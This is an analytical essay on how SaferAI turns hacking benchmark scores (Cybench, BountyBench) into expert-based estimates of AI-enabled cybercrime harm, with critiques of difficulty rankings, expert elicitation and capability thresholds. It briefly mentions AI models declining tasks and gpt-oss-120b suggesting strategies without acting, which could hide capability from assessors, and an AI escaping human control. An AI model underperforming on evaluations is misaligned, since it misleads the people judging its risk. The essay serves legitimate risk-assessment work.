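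The average position of the five solved tasks is 22.6. Five positions drawn at random from 47 would average 24, so the ranking did almost no better than chance at predicting which tasks this agent would solve. Five successes are too few to prove the ranking useless, since random draws of five would often average anywhere from about 12 to 36 and a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. But the results clearly rule out a strict order, in which the agent would have solved the first five tasks, with an average position of 3.

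Luck may explain part of this, since the agent had three attempts at each task, whereas the experts had to imagine a system that solves its hardest task more than nine times in ten. The type of task may also matter. The titles in the team's ranking name the flaw, but an agent doing a detect task isn't told what it is. If the AI model that made the ranking also had information about the flaw, it may have rated how hard the flaw was to exploit. A flaw that is easy to exploit can still be hard to find in a large program.

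Cybench's order holds up better, but models do not follow it strictly either. Zhang and colleagues report how many tasks each model solved and the slowest task among them, which allows a partial check. Llama 3 70B solved two tasks, one with a time of 9 minutes. The benchmark has at least five quicker tasks, so the model must have failed at least four of them. The same reasoning shows that at least seven of the eight models each failed a task quicker than the slowest one it solved.

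Zhang and colleagues also calculated scores that give more weight to slower tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each solved three tasks. If the tasks formed a perfect difficulty scale, both models would have solved the same three and had the same weighted score, but Gemini scored 3.76% and Llama 3.05%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks in a single-attempt test and seven in a separate test with three attempts, but its weighted scores were 8.38% and 7.97%, so it can't have solved the same seven both times.

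Stanford's online catalogue of Zhang and colleagues' results arranges the eight models' scores in a grid, with the strongest models and easiest tasks towards one corner. In a perfect Guttman scale, a staircase-shaped line would separate every success from every failure. The catalogue isn't suitable for counting exceptions to this pattern, because it gives partial credit and its chart shows only 24 of the 40 tasks. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. It lists a solve rate of 3% for a task called Urgent, but two of the eight models scored a third of the marks, which alone would make the average 8%.

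One large exception in the catalogue is Urgent, a task in which the system has to open an email file and find the flag in it. People solved it quickly, and it ranks third by first solve time, but the AI models almost always failed. They solved Packed Away, which ranks sixth and involves unpacking a program, 69% of the time. The inconsistencies in the catalogue are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

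This exception matters for the risk models because Urgent represented the lowest capability level among the five Cybench tasks that Murray and colleagues showed to their human experts. The experts had to imagine a system that could solve Urgent and very little beyond it, but the models of 2024 could solve several harder tasks and not Urgent.

### Why models find different tasks hard

Some failures have little to do with hacking. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their agent software in which the model had to end each command with a special character to run it, where a person would press Enter. GPT-4o included the character in one attempt at the task Urgent, but in another it left the character out, got no output, and concluded that something was wrong with the terminal. It issued eight more commands before it first included the character, and then left it out again.

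A different software change affected GPT-4o's results on It Has Begun, a task that the fastest team solved in seven minutes. The flag is split into two pieces, both hidden in a script. When the software told GPT-4o to reflect on each result, it identified the flag as incomplete and kept looking. Without that instruction, it failed all three attempts because it submitted incomplete answers. The order of difficulty for a model therefore depends partly on its software, so a ranking based on one agent may not hold for another.

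Refusals can have a similar effect. Two of the Claude models in the 2024 tests sometimes declined a task on ethical grounds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a subtler behavior in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which sometimes suggested strategies for a task without carrying them out. The report says this may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hard tasks. An assessor who read that zero as a lack of ability could underestimate what the model would do for someone who removed its safeguards. The report also warns that Cybench's difficulty labels don't always match how AI models perform.

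A benchmark's tasks may also have no single order of difficulty. Cybench has 16 cryptography tasks, 8 in web security, 6 in reverse engineering, 4 each in forensics and miscellaneous skills, and 2 in exploitation. Ranking them together assumes that one general ability determines success at all of them. This was roughly true in 2024, when the models that solved tasks that had taken human teams longer also tended to solve more tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were generalists, and that a specialised agent might solve extremely hard tasks of one type and few of any other. The ranking would work least well for such an agent, which might be very useful to a criminal group that needed only one skill.

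### Estimating difficulty from results

Instead of asking people or an AI model which tasks look hard, an assessor can work out difficulty from the results of many AI systems. Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse test questions, does this and allows for exceptions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, on the same scale:

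$$P(\text{solve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the system's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty and 90% if it is 2.2 units above. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full table of successes and failures.

Exceptions to the order are normal in this model. A system with a 73% chance of solving an easy task and a 50% chance of solving a harder one will fail the easy task and solve the hard one about 13% of the time (0.27 × 0.5). A fuller version of the theory multiplies $\theta-b$ by a number that measures how sharply a task separates weaker systems from stronger ones. As that number grows, the chance of success jumps more abruptly from near 0 to near 1 and exceptions become rarer, until they disappear in the extreme case, a Guttman scale.

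The Rasch model also offers a way to rate the system that solved tasks 1, 2 and 4. It gives the same ability estimate to any two systems that solved the same number of tasks from the same set, regardless of which ones. If the model is roughly right, the number of tasks a system solved is therefore a better guide to its ability than the hardest task it solved, since that success could be a fluke.

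The drawback is the amount of data needed. Suppose eight AI systems attempt a task and each has a 50% chance of solving it. Even if their abilities were known exactly, the 95% margin of error on the task's difficulty would be about 1.4 units either way, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 20% or 80%. More runs of the same eight systems would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't show whether the same tasks are hard for other systems. Leaked answers are another problem, because a task will look easy if its solution was in the training data.

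If every system fails a task, the results show only that it is hard, and the program estimating difficulty can raise its estimate without limit. An assessor could instead estimate the difficulty of these tasks from first solve time, by fitting a line relating difficulty to this human time on tasks that some systems have solved, then extending it to the rest. This seems better than using either source alone, although nobody could check the extended part of the line until some system solved those tasks.

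In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define difficulty as the success rate across a representative sample of AI models, which is close to item response theory. But they then rank the tasks by human solving time or an AI model's judgement. By their definition, Urgent would have been among the harder of Cybench's quick tasks in 2024. Murray and colleagues presumably had little choice for BountyBench, because the best agents had solved so few of the detect tasks.

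### How much a ranking is worth

The team doesn't claim that the order is strict. The cyber report lists as a limitation that a system which solves a 40-minute task should not be expected to solve every quicker one. Murray and colleagues also found that the language models standing in for experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a harder task than from an easier one. Those estimates are inconsistent if being able to solve the harder task implies being able to solve the easier one, but the team suggests that the models' estimates may reflect difficulty more accurately than the ranking does. The human experts' estimates rose with difficulty, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give higher numbers for later tasks.

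A harder task isn't always more useful to an attacker. When the human experts discussed how a ransomware gang gets into a network, some thought that a task involving the web server software Gunicorn might give more uplift than tasks ranked as harder, because it was closer to the flaws such gangs exploit. An assessor who considers only the hardest task solved could miss a moderately hard one that matters more for the attack.

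For Cybench, it would be safer to divide the 40 tasks into bands, such as five bands of eight ordered by first solve time. An assessor could then ask experts about a system that solves nearly everything in the first three bands and little beyond them. This needs no more estimates than before. A task that is four places out of position would often stay in the same band, and one odd task such as Urgent would no longer define a capability level. Anthropic's three-band results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, given earlier, show a clear trend even though the model sometimes solved the slowest tasks and often failed those in the middle.

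Grouping the BountyBench tasks into bands wouldn't fix the ranking, because the best agent's successes were spread across the whole list. Until there are more results, it would be better to show experts the tasks that a particular agent solved and ask what an attacker could do with that agent. The answers would apply only to that agent, so the assessor would lose the main benefit of a ranking, which is being able to reuse the estimates for future systems. But a reusable estimate is of little use if it describes a system unlike any that exists.

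Ranking matters least at the two ends of the scale. A system that solves every task, or none, has the same level however the tasks are ranked. The ranking therefore doesn't affect the team's estimates for AI that saturates both benchmarks, but it does affect their estimates for the AI of late 2025, which are the ones a developer would need when deciding whether to release a model.

A difficulty ranking is also hard to check before it is needed. In 2024, models working without help had together solved only 8 of Cybench's 40 tasks, so the results gave no information about the order of the other 32. On BountyBench's detect tasks, eight agents had 13 successes between them, so at least 27 of the 40 original flaws were not found by any agent. An assessor who wants to know what solving one of these unsolved tasks would mean has to trust the ranking without any evidence from AI systems.

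Evidence for or against a difficulty ranking arrives as systems improve, but by then the benchmark has less room to measure further progress. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity language model, reports that the best two systems in an earlier comparison had solved 28 and 27 of 33 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each. Results like these could show whether systems solved the slower tasks later than the quicker ones. Researchers would need to know which tasks each generation of models solved. Developers could help by publishing results for every task and every attempt instead of one overall percentage.

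## Converting a benchmark score into a risk estimate

To turn a difficulty ranking into probabilities and dollar amounts, SaferAI's team asks experts what attackers could do with an AI system at several points in the ranking, then works out which point a real system has reached. No data link Cybench scores to successful ransomware attacks, so only the experts' judgement connects the score to the risk.

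### Choosing tasks and questioning experts

Experts don't have time to consider every task in a benchmark, so in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues pick tasks at fixed intervals along the ranking. They then check each task's neighbours and swap in any that test a skill the sample lacks. The five Cybench tasks that human experts saw for the cyber report are far from evenly spaced, perhaps because of these swaps. They rank 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th out of 42. The widest gap, between 11th and 24th, is roughly where the team placed the best AI of the time.

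For each task, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if it had full access to an AI system and this were the hardest task the system could solve. For other risk factors, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the amount of damage. A task counts as the hardest a system can solve if the system succeeds more than nine times in ten on it and on all easier tasks, and usually fails on harder ones. The team encourages the experts to consider what else such a system could do, since a criminal group rarely needs to solve the benchmark task itself.

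Each expert answers with four numbers. For example, an expert might give 30% as the lowest plausible value, 60% as the highest and 40% as the best guess, and be 80% confident that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Experts choose their own confidence level because research on expert judgement suggests that this reduces overconfidence.

The procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is a version of the Delphi method. Experts answer separately, see and discuss each other's answers, and then revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. The team then combines the revised answers mathematically.

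Experts also see the baseline value, and they could just add a little to whatever number they are given. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this while an expert reviewed a baseline model. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer checking baseline figures, which is easier than judging the effect of an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

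### From ranges to a total

The team turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For a probability, it uses a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For a quantity, it uses a PERT distribution, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$. Its mean is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

If an expert thinks the most likely number of gangs is 10, and the fitted minimum and maximum are 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. The mean is higher than 10 because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

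A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. It picks an expert at random, draws one value for each risk factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an estimate of expected annual harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of estimates.

Using only one expert per draw matters. Suppose one expert gives each of five attack steps a 90% chance of success and another gives each step 60%. Their answers imply overall success rates of 59% and 8%, which average 33%. If the simulation mixed their answers step by step, the average would fall to 24%, and the result would no longer show how far apart the two experts are.

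The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A few enormous attacks may account for much of the damage. Murray and colleagues doubt that experts can allow for such attacks by intuition, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

### The 2025 pilot

In a much simpler first trial of this approach, Murray and colleagues considered a criminal group that uses targeted phishing emails to get into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They asked about a single step, whether the group would succeed in developing and deploying malware once the phishing had worked. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated a 25% chance of success without AI.

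The team invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered all the questions. It excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The published table of answers also lists seven people, but two have no entries after the second task, so the results for the three hardest tasks come from five people.

The experts worked in two separate groups. They had 15 minutes per task, half of it for reading and making a first estimate. The averages below come from the final answers in that table.

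| Hardest task the AI can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers to estimate values between the five tasks. They concluded that the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If every other risk factor stayed the same, expected harm would rise in proportion, so a baseline of $100 million a year would become $120 to $140 million with the early 2025 models and $160 to $260 million at saturation. The other factors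 would probably change, because better malware tools might also attract more criminals.

The saturation figures are the relevant ones for today's leading models, which solve nearly all of Cybench. But for the hardest task, two experts gave a final answer of 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%, so none was between 40% and 65%. That range may fairly describe uncertainty about the average, but a reader would probably misread it as meaning that the experts thought something like 50% was likely.

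### Why the two groups disagreed

The groups gave almost the same answer for the easiest task, but their answers for the fourth, Just Another Pickle Jail, were 25 percentage points apart. In this task, the AI system has to escape from a program that loads stored Python objects but blocks most ways to run commands. Group A estimated that an AI that could do this would multiply expected harm by 2.3 (58% against the 25% baseline), while Group B estimated 1.3 (33%).

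Group A reasoned that an AI that could solve such hard problems would greatly help the many criminal groups with limited technical skills. They also thought the harder tasks were nearly as complicated as real malware development. Group B thought that a CTF task is an isolated puzzle, while real malware work involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model effectively.

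The two groups mostly agreed on how hard the task was. One member of Group B wrote that they could not have solved it within four hours, but gave a final answer of only 33%, because building tools around an AI model is hard. For the next task, the same person wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about difficulty and more about whether the challenge resembled a real network.

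More CTF scores wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagreed about how to interpret them. Murray and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend evaluations closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies. A controlled test could measure how much better criminals of average skill build malware with an AI model. Group B would have to raise its risk estimate if the improvement were large, and Group A would have to lower its own if the improvement were slight.

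The gap between the groups also widened after discussion. Before they discussed the fourth task, Group A averaged 52% and Group B 34%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 25 points, mostly because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, closer to the other two. With so few people this could easily be chance, but it would also happen if people adjusted their estimates towards those of others in their group. If all the experts had talked together, they might have settled on one view, and the final range would have looked much narrower without anyone having learned more about malware. Splitting experts into separate groups is an easy way to find out how much their agreement depends on whom they talk to.

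The pilot had several other weaknesses. Experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task. The experts gave single figures without ranges. They also weren't sure whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or consistently, which is presumably why the later papers specify success nine times in ten.

### Placing a real score on the ranking

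The experts' answers describe hypothetical systems, each defined by the hardest task it can solve. To apply those answers to a real system, an assessor has to decide which hypothetical system it most resembles. In an appendix to the cyber report, Murray and colleagues show how they did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 55% on the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran.

1. 55% of 37 tasks is about 20 tasks.
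2. The team assumes that the model would have failed the five tasks Anthropic didn't run, so its score is 20 out of 42, or 48%.
3. It then assumes that these 20 successes were the 20 easiest tasks. The 20th is RPGO, which took the fastest human team 45 minutes.
4. Experts never gave estimates for RPGO, so the team moves down to the nearest task they did consider. For the simulated experts, who considered ten tasks, this is Labyrinth Linguist (19th, 43 minutes). For the human experts, who considered five, it is Primary Knowledge (11th, 11 minutes).

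The human estimates for late-2025 AI therefore apply to a system that can't reliably solve any task that took people longer than 11 minutes.

The team tried two other methods, based on Anthropic's separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Method | Level reached | Task used with human estimates | Task used with simulated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | RPGO | Primary Knowledge | Labyrinth Linguist |
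| Easy tasks only, where the model scored about 99% | Tasks under 21 minutes | Primary Knowledge | Primary Knowledge |
| Easy tasks plus half of the medium ones | RPGO | Primary Knowledge | Labyrinth Linguist |

Murray and colleagues call the results "almost perfectly consistent". But the agreement on the human side means very little, because any level from 11th to 23rd rounds down to Primary Knowledge, so a system that solved 11 tasks would get the same risk estimate as one that solved 23. A score just above that range can change the estimate a lot. Elsewhere, the cyber report gives Sonnet 4.5's score as 60%, which would be 25 of the 42 tasks and would move the model up to Partial Tenacity (24th) for both kinds of expert.

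Rounding down also makes AI look less dangerous than the experts' answers imply. An assessor could interpolate instead, as the pilot did. RPGO is about 70% of the way from Primary Knowledge to Partial Tenacity by rank, so a simple estimate would give the experts' answer for Partial Tenacity 70% of the weight. The team's software already allows this, because it can accept probabilities over several levels in place of a single level.

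### Reliable success and average scores

The experts who answered the question imagined a system that succeeds on a task more than nine times in ten, but the benchmark score that the team looks up is usually an average over attempts. A system that succeeded half the time on every Cybench task would score 50%. The overall-score method would place it halfway up the ranking, even though it can't solve any of the tasks by the experts' definition.

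Sonnet 4.5's score of about 50% on the medium tasks could mean that it always solves half of them, that it solves each one half the time, or something in between. Using only the easy tasks fits the experts' definition best, and would lower the model's level from Labyrinth Linguist to Primary Knowledge for the simulated experts.

However, the definition may be too strict for attacks in which a criminal loses little by failing. It would be better to choose the required success rate separately for each attack step, tell the experts what it is, and use the same rate when placing a real system. This requires results from repeated runs of each task, which developers rarely publish.

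BountyBench does have task-by-task results, but the tasks that the best agent solved are scattered across the ranking. Murray and colleagues add up the ranks of the five solved tasks (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41) and get 113. They then work out how many tasks a system would have to solve, starting from the easiest, to reach a similar total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they place the agent at level 14.

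This gives the agent some credit for its harder successes without implying that it can solve every task up to the 41st. Oddly, though, an agent that solved only the 41st task would still reach level 8, one level above an agent that solved the seven easiest. The difficulty ranking did little better than chance at predicting which tasks this agent solved, so no rule for placing the agent on that ranking could be very accurate.

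The team also seems to have made a mistake in using the result. Only the simulated experts considered the 14th-ranked task, so the team bases the human estimates on a task involving the chat program LibreChat. This task is ranked 13th in the text, but in the report's table the LibreChat task that the experts considered is ranked 16th, which is above the agent's level. If the table is right, the team should have moved down to the 3rd-ranked task, and its human-based estimates for the AI of late 2025 are too high for the five factors tied to BountyBench.

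### Results for the nine scenarios

The cyber report applies the full procedure to only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked in their own time over several weeks, and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) led an online discussion between rounds.

For all nine scenarios, the team also simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts answered only once because a second round made little difference. Their answers all came from one model, so they were not independent, and they varied less than the human experts' answers. Sonnet 4.5 was also the model whose Cybench score set the level for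 current AI, so it was in effect estimating how much a system like itself would help criminals.

According to the resulting estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and risk increased further at saturation. None of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not clearly help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Among the reasons the simulated experts gave were that more attacks would be more likely to attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

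The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states, where current AI appeared to reduce risk. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may happen sometimes, but a lasting reduction seems unlikely because attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help.

Another reason, according to Murray and colleagues, is that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one. In the earlier example of 10 gangs, the minimum was 1, the maximum was 40 and the mean was 13.5. If a simulated expert kept the best guess of 10 but gave a range of 5 to 15, the mean would fall to 10. Estimated risk would then drop by about a quarter, even though the expert thought AI made no difference. The same problem affected individual factors in three other scenarios,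 so the estimates probably understate uplift there too.

#### How uncertain the estimates are

Human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas an expert can imagine any number of attacks. It may also be because nobody had seen an AI system that could solve the hardest tasks. The distribution of total risk widened with AI capability in almost every scenario, so the estimates are least certain for the most dangerous systems.

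The experts' own ranges are only a rough guide to this uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly followed this pattern. The data also include a few strange answers. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

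Human estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench than on Cybench, so a factor's projected growth depends partly on which benchmark the team assigned to it. For example, if the team had used BountyBench for the cost of recovering data, the projected increase in that cost might have been larger.

The simulated experts' total also differed greatly from the human experts' total. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates could therefore be far too low.

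Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, partly because simulated experts are still experimental. They think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. This is reasonable if the errors are similar across scenarios, but the fault in the ranges affected some scenarios more than others and may have helped turn an increase into a decrease in two of them. A defender who wants to use the results to set priorities should first check whether the experts' best guesses change in the same direction as the calculated means.

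### Risk estimates and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly rely on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which specify when to add safeguards but do not quantify the expected harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

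SaferAI, which developed the risk models, also produced the assessment, and its criteria follow a framework that SaferAI staff had proposed. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. The scores also reflect whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas assessed. This suggests that some of the weakness comes from a lack of good methods, as well as a lack of effort.

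The main argument for risk estimates is that setting a capability threshold already implies one. A company that requires extra safeguards at one level of hacking ability, but not at the level below, must believe that the risk at the lower level is acceptable. Stating that belief as a number lets others dispute it and makes it obvious if the company later accepts more risk. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. An estimate can also include the combined effect of several modest improvements that multiply together, which a company could miss if it checked each capability against its own threshold.

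Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test components and learn from a huge number of flights. Nobody has comparable data on criminals using AI, so a numerical limit on AI risk would be much harder to check.

Thresholds are quick to apply and don't depend on a new round of expert opinion. A company can run a test overnight, while collecting estimates for a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. A threshold fixed in advance is also harder to argue with when a release is due. In the pilot, the choice between Group A and Group B changed the estimated effect of a very capable model by almost a factor of two, so a company that wanted to release such a model could choose experts who thought like Group B,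 and its calculation would still look rigorous. Thresholds also work for risks with no historical baseline, such as an AI system escaping human control. But they are only useful if the company commits to a definite response, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

A company can combine the two approaches by using risk estimates to set a threshold, then using the threshold for everyday decisions. Stelling and colleagues similarly recommend using risk models to justify thresholds for capabilities and safeguards.

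The pilot shows how hard the first part would be. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards before it releases any model that would increase expected harm by more than half. With other factors fixed, that means a success rate above 37.5%. Group A's estimates pass this level at Network Tools, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes. Group B's don't pass it until Frog WAF, which took five and a half hours. The average of all the answers passes it at Just Another Pickle Jail, but there is no particular reason to trust the average when the experts split into two camps. A cautious company would put the threshold at the 42-minute task and raise it only if an uplift study showed Group B was right.

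## Checking whether scores track harm outside the test

In SaferAI's models, experts supplied every number that links a benchmark score to a risk, and nobody has yet shown that those numbers are right. The numbers could be wrong in three ways. A high score might not reflect the skill that the benchmark is meant to test. The skill might be genuine but not much use in a real break-in. Or AI might help with real break-ins but add little to total losses, because something else limits how much damage criminals do.

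An AI system that solves a login puzzle in a test may not help a gang do more harm. If the system found the solution online, it may not be able to hack anything. If it worked out the solution itself, it may still fail in a company network where it has to find the one machine that matters among 300 and any wrong guess could set off an alarm. Even if it gets the gang into twice as many networks, the gang may have nobody free to negotiate with the extra victims.

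| Question | Evidence that would help | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score measure the intended skill? | New private tasks, and transcripts of how the system got its answers | Whether the skill works against a defended network |
| Does the skill carry over to real operations? | Trials of a realistic operation with and without AI, and detailed records of intrusions | Whether attackers would use the system, and how often |
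| Do more capable operations cause more harm? | Figures on attacks and losses, with data on which attackers used AI | How much harm the same attackers would have caused without AI |

Audits for faulty tasks and cheating mostly help establish whether a score measures skill. There is much less evidence on whether that skill carries over to real settings or leads to harm. The working draft of Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that isolated tasks leave out the uncertainty of a real campaign and how each step depends on earlier ones. A system that solves isolated tasks 80% of the time would complete six in a row only 26% of the time, unless it could retry.

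### How often anyone checks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including Cybench and CVE-Bench. They found few attempts to compare benchmark scores with real outcomes, though they don't give a count. The main exception they identify is MEDFAIR, which links fairness scores for medical AI to established measures of clinical performance.

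The closest figure they give is that 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. This is a much weaker condition, because a benchmark can follow a regulator's list of forbidden topics without anyone knowing whether models that do badly on it hurt more people. Most of the 210 test models for harmful or biased text, so the percentage may not hold for hacking benchmarks.

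Yu and colleagues also show how little of a harm estimate comes from the benchmark. In one example, they estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3.65\text{ million} \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

Yu and colleagues estimate annual copyright damages at $10,000 by multiplying five factors, each rounded to roughly the nearest power of ten. Only one factor, a failure rate of 0.6%, is a benchmark result. The others are the share of queries that try to get around the model's safeguards, the share of violations that lead to legal action, the number of queries per year, and a typical damages award. Doubling the failure rate would double the estimate, while using awards at the high end of the past range, about $2.9 million, would raise it roughly ninety-fold. The estimate is only an illustration,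 partly because nobody knows how many of those queries concern copyright.

Models with the same benchmark score can also cause very different amounts of harm. In a test of how AI models respond to teenagers in a mental-health crisis, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in one category. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm was about 14 times greater for OpenAI's model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They based this estimate on assumed numbers of users and conversations and didn't observe actual harm.

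### The case against cyber benchmarks

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes the fullest argument that hacking benchmarks don't measure risk. It starts from a standard division of risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences. Someone who builds a benchmark has identified a hazard. The results show how reliably a model can do the task, which is part of estimating frequency, but not whether attackers will use the model for that task or how much damage they would do.

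Lukošiūtė and Swanda think attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't have attacked before.

The main example is phishing. Language models can write fluent emails very cheaply, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. The count then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

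If losing free web addresses cut phishing that sharply, writing the emails probably wasn't what held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark for persuasive emails would then measure a quality those scammers avoid.

They also cite a precedent from image recognition. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image can make an AI system misidentify it. More than 7,700 papers that cite it discuss such attacks on image classifiers, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

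The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks because it measures the number of attacks, not the losses from them. If AI doubled the share of recipients who fell for an email, losses could double while the number of attacks stayed the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may be slow to adopt the technology. The image precedent seems only partly relevant, since those attacks required specialist mathematics to do what a mask could do, while anyone can ask a chatbot to fix a script.

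#### What they would measure instead

Lukošiūtė and Swanda want tests that are based on what attackers are known to do and that compare AI systems with the tools attackers already have. They also want researchers to report costs. They cite an estimate by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as skilled human labour on tasks both could do. A saving that large could make some unprofitable attacks worthwhile even if the AI system were no better than a person. They would also track how easy a capability is to obtain, since a system that only its inventors can operate is unlikely to spread among criminals.

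To show how this might work, they wrote 100 neutrally phrased questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant during a break-in. For example, someone who wants to steal passwords might ask how to search a computer's memory for certain strings. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% to 99% of these questions, and gave correct answers 33% to 55% of the time. The same models answered only 8% to 34% of the openly malicious requests taken from an existing benchmark.

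Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that the risk was moderate despite these results, because the assistants sped up familiar techniques without allowing new ones, and a complete beginner still couldn't have carried out an attack. This is a reasonable reading of 2024 models, but it is a judgement made without data on how many attackers used assistants or what they gained. SaferAI's equation includes the factors that benchmarks leave out, but its estimates of how AI affects each one still come from expert opinion.

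Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning, even for skills that criminals don't use yet. They accept that their own list of factors is probably incomplete, but argue that researchers have limited time and have to choose somehow. The objection seems stronger than they allow for a developer about to release a model, because a year of flat crime figures is weak evidence about a system with abilities that no criminal has had before.

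### Where AI could make attacks cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, examines which stages of an attack are expensive for the attacker and whether AI makes them cheaper. The paper compares this to measuring inflation, where statisticians price the same basket of goods every year. Its basket contains seven common kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws.

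They chose the basket using more than 12,000 records from Google's threat analysts. Murray and colleagues call these AI-powered cyber incidents, which suggests 12,000 attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly call them attempts to use AI in attacks, and the dataset they describe covers the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The examples include looking up published flaws, improving fraudulent emails and asking for help with scripts. Some of this may have contributed to real break-ins, but the records don't show how much.

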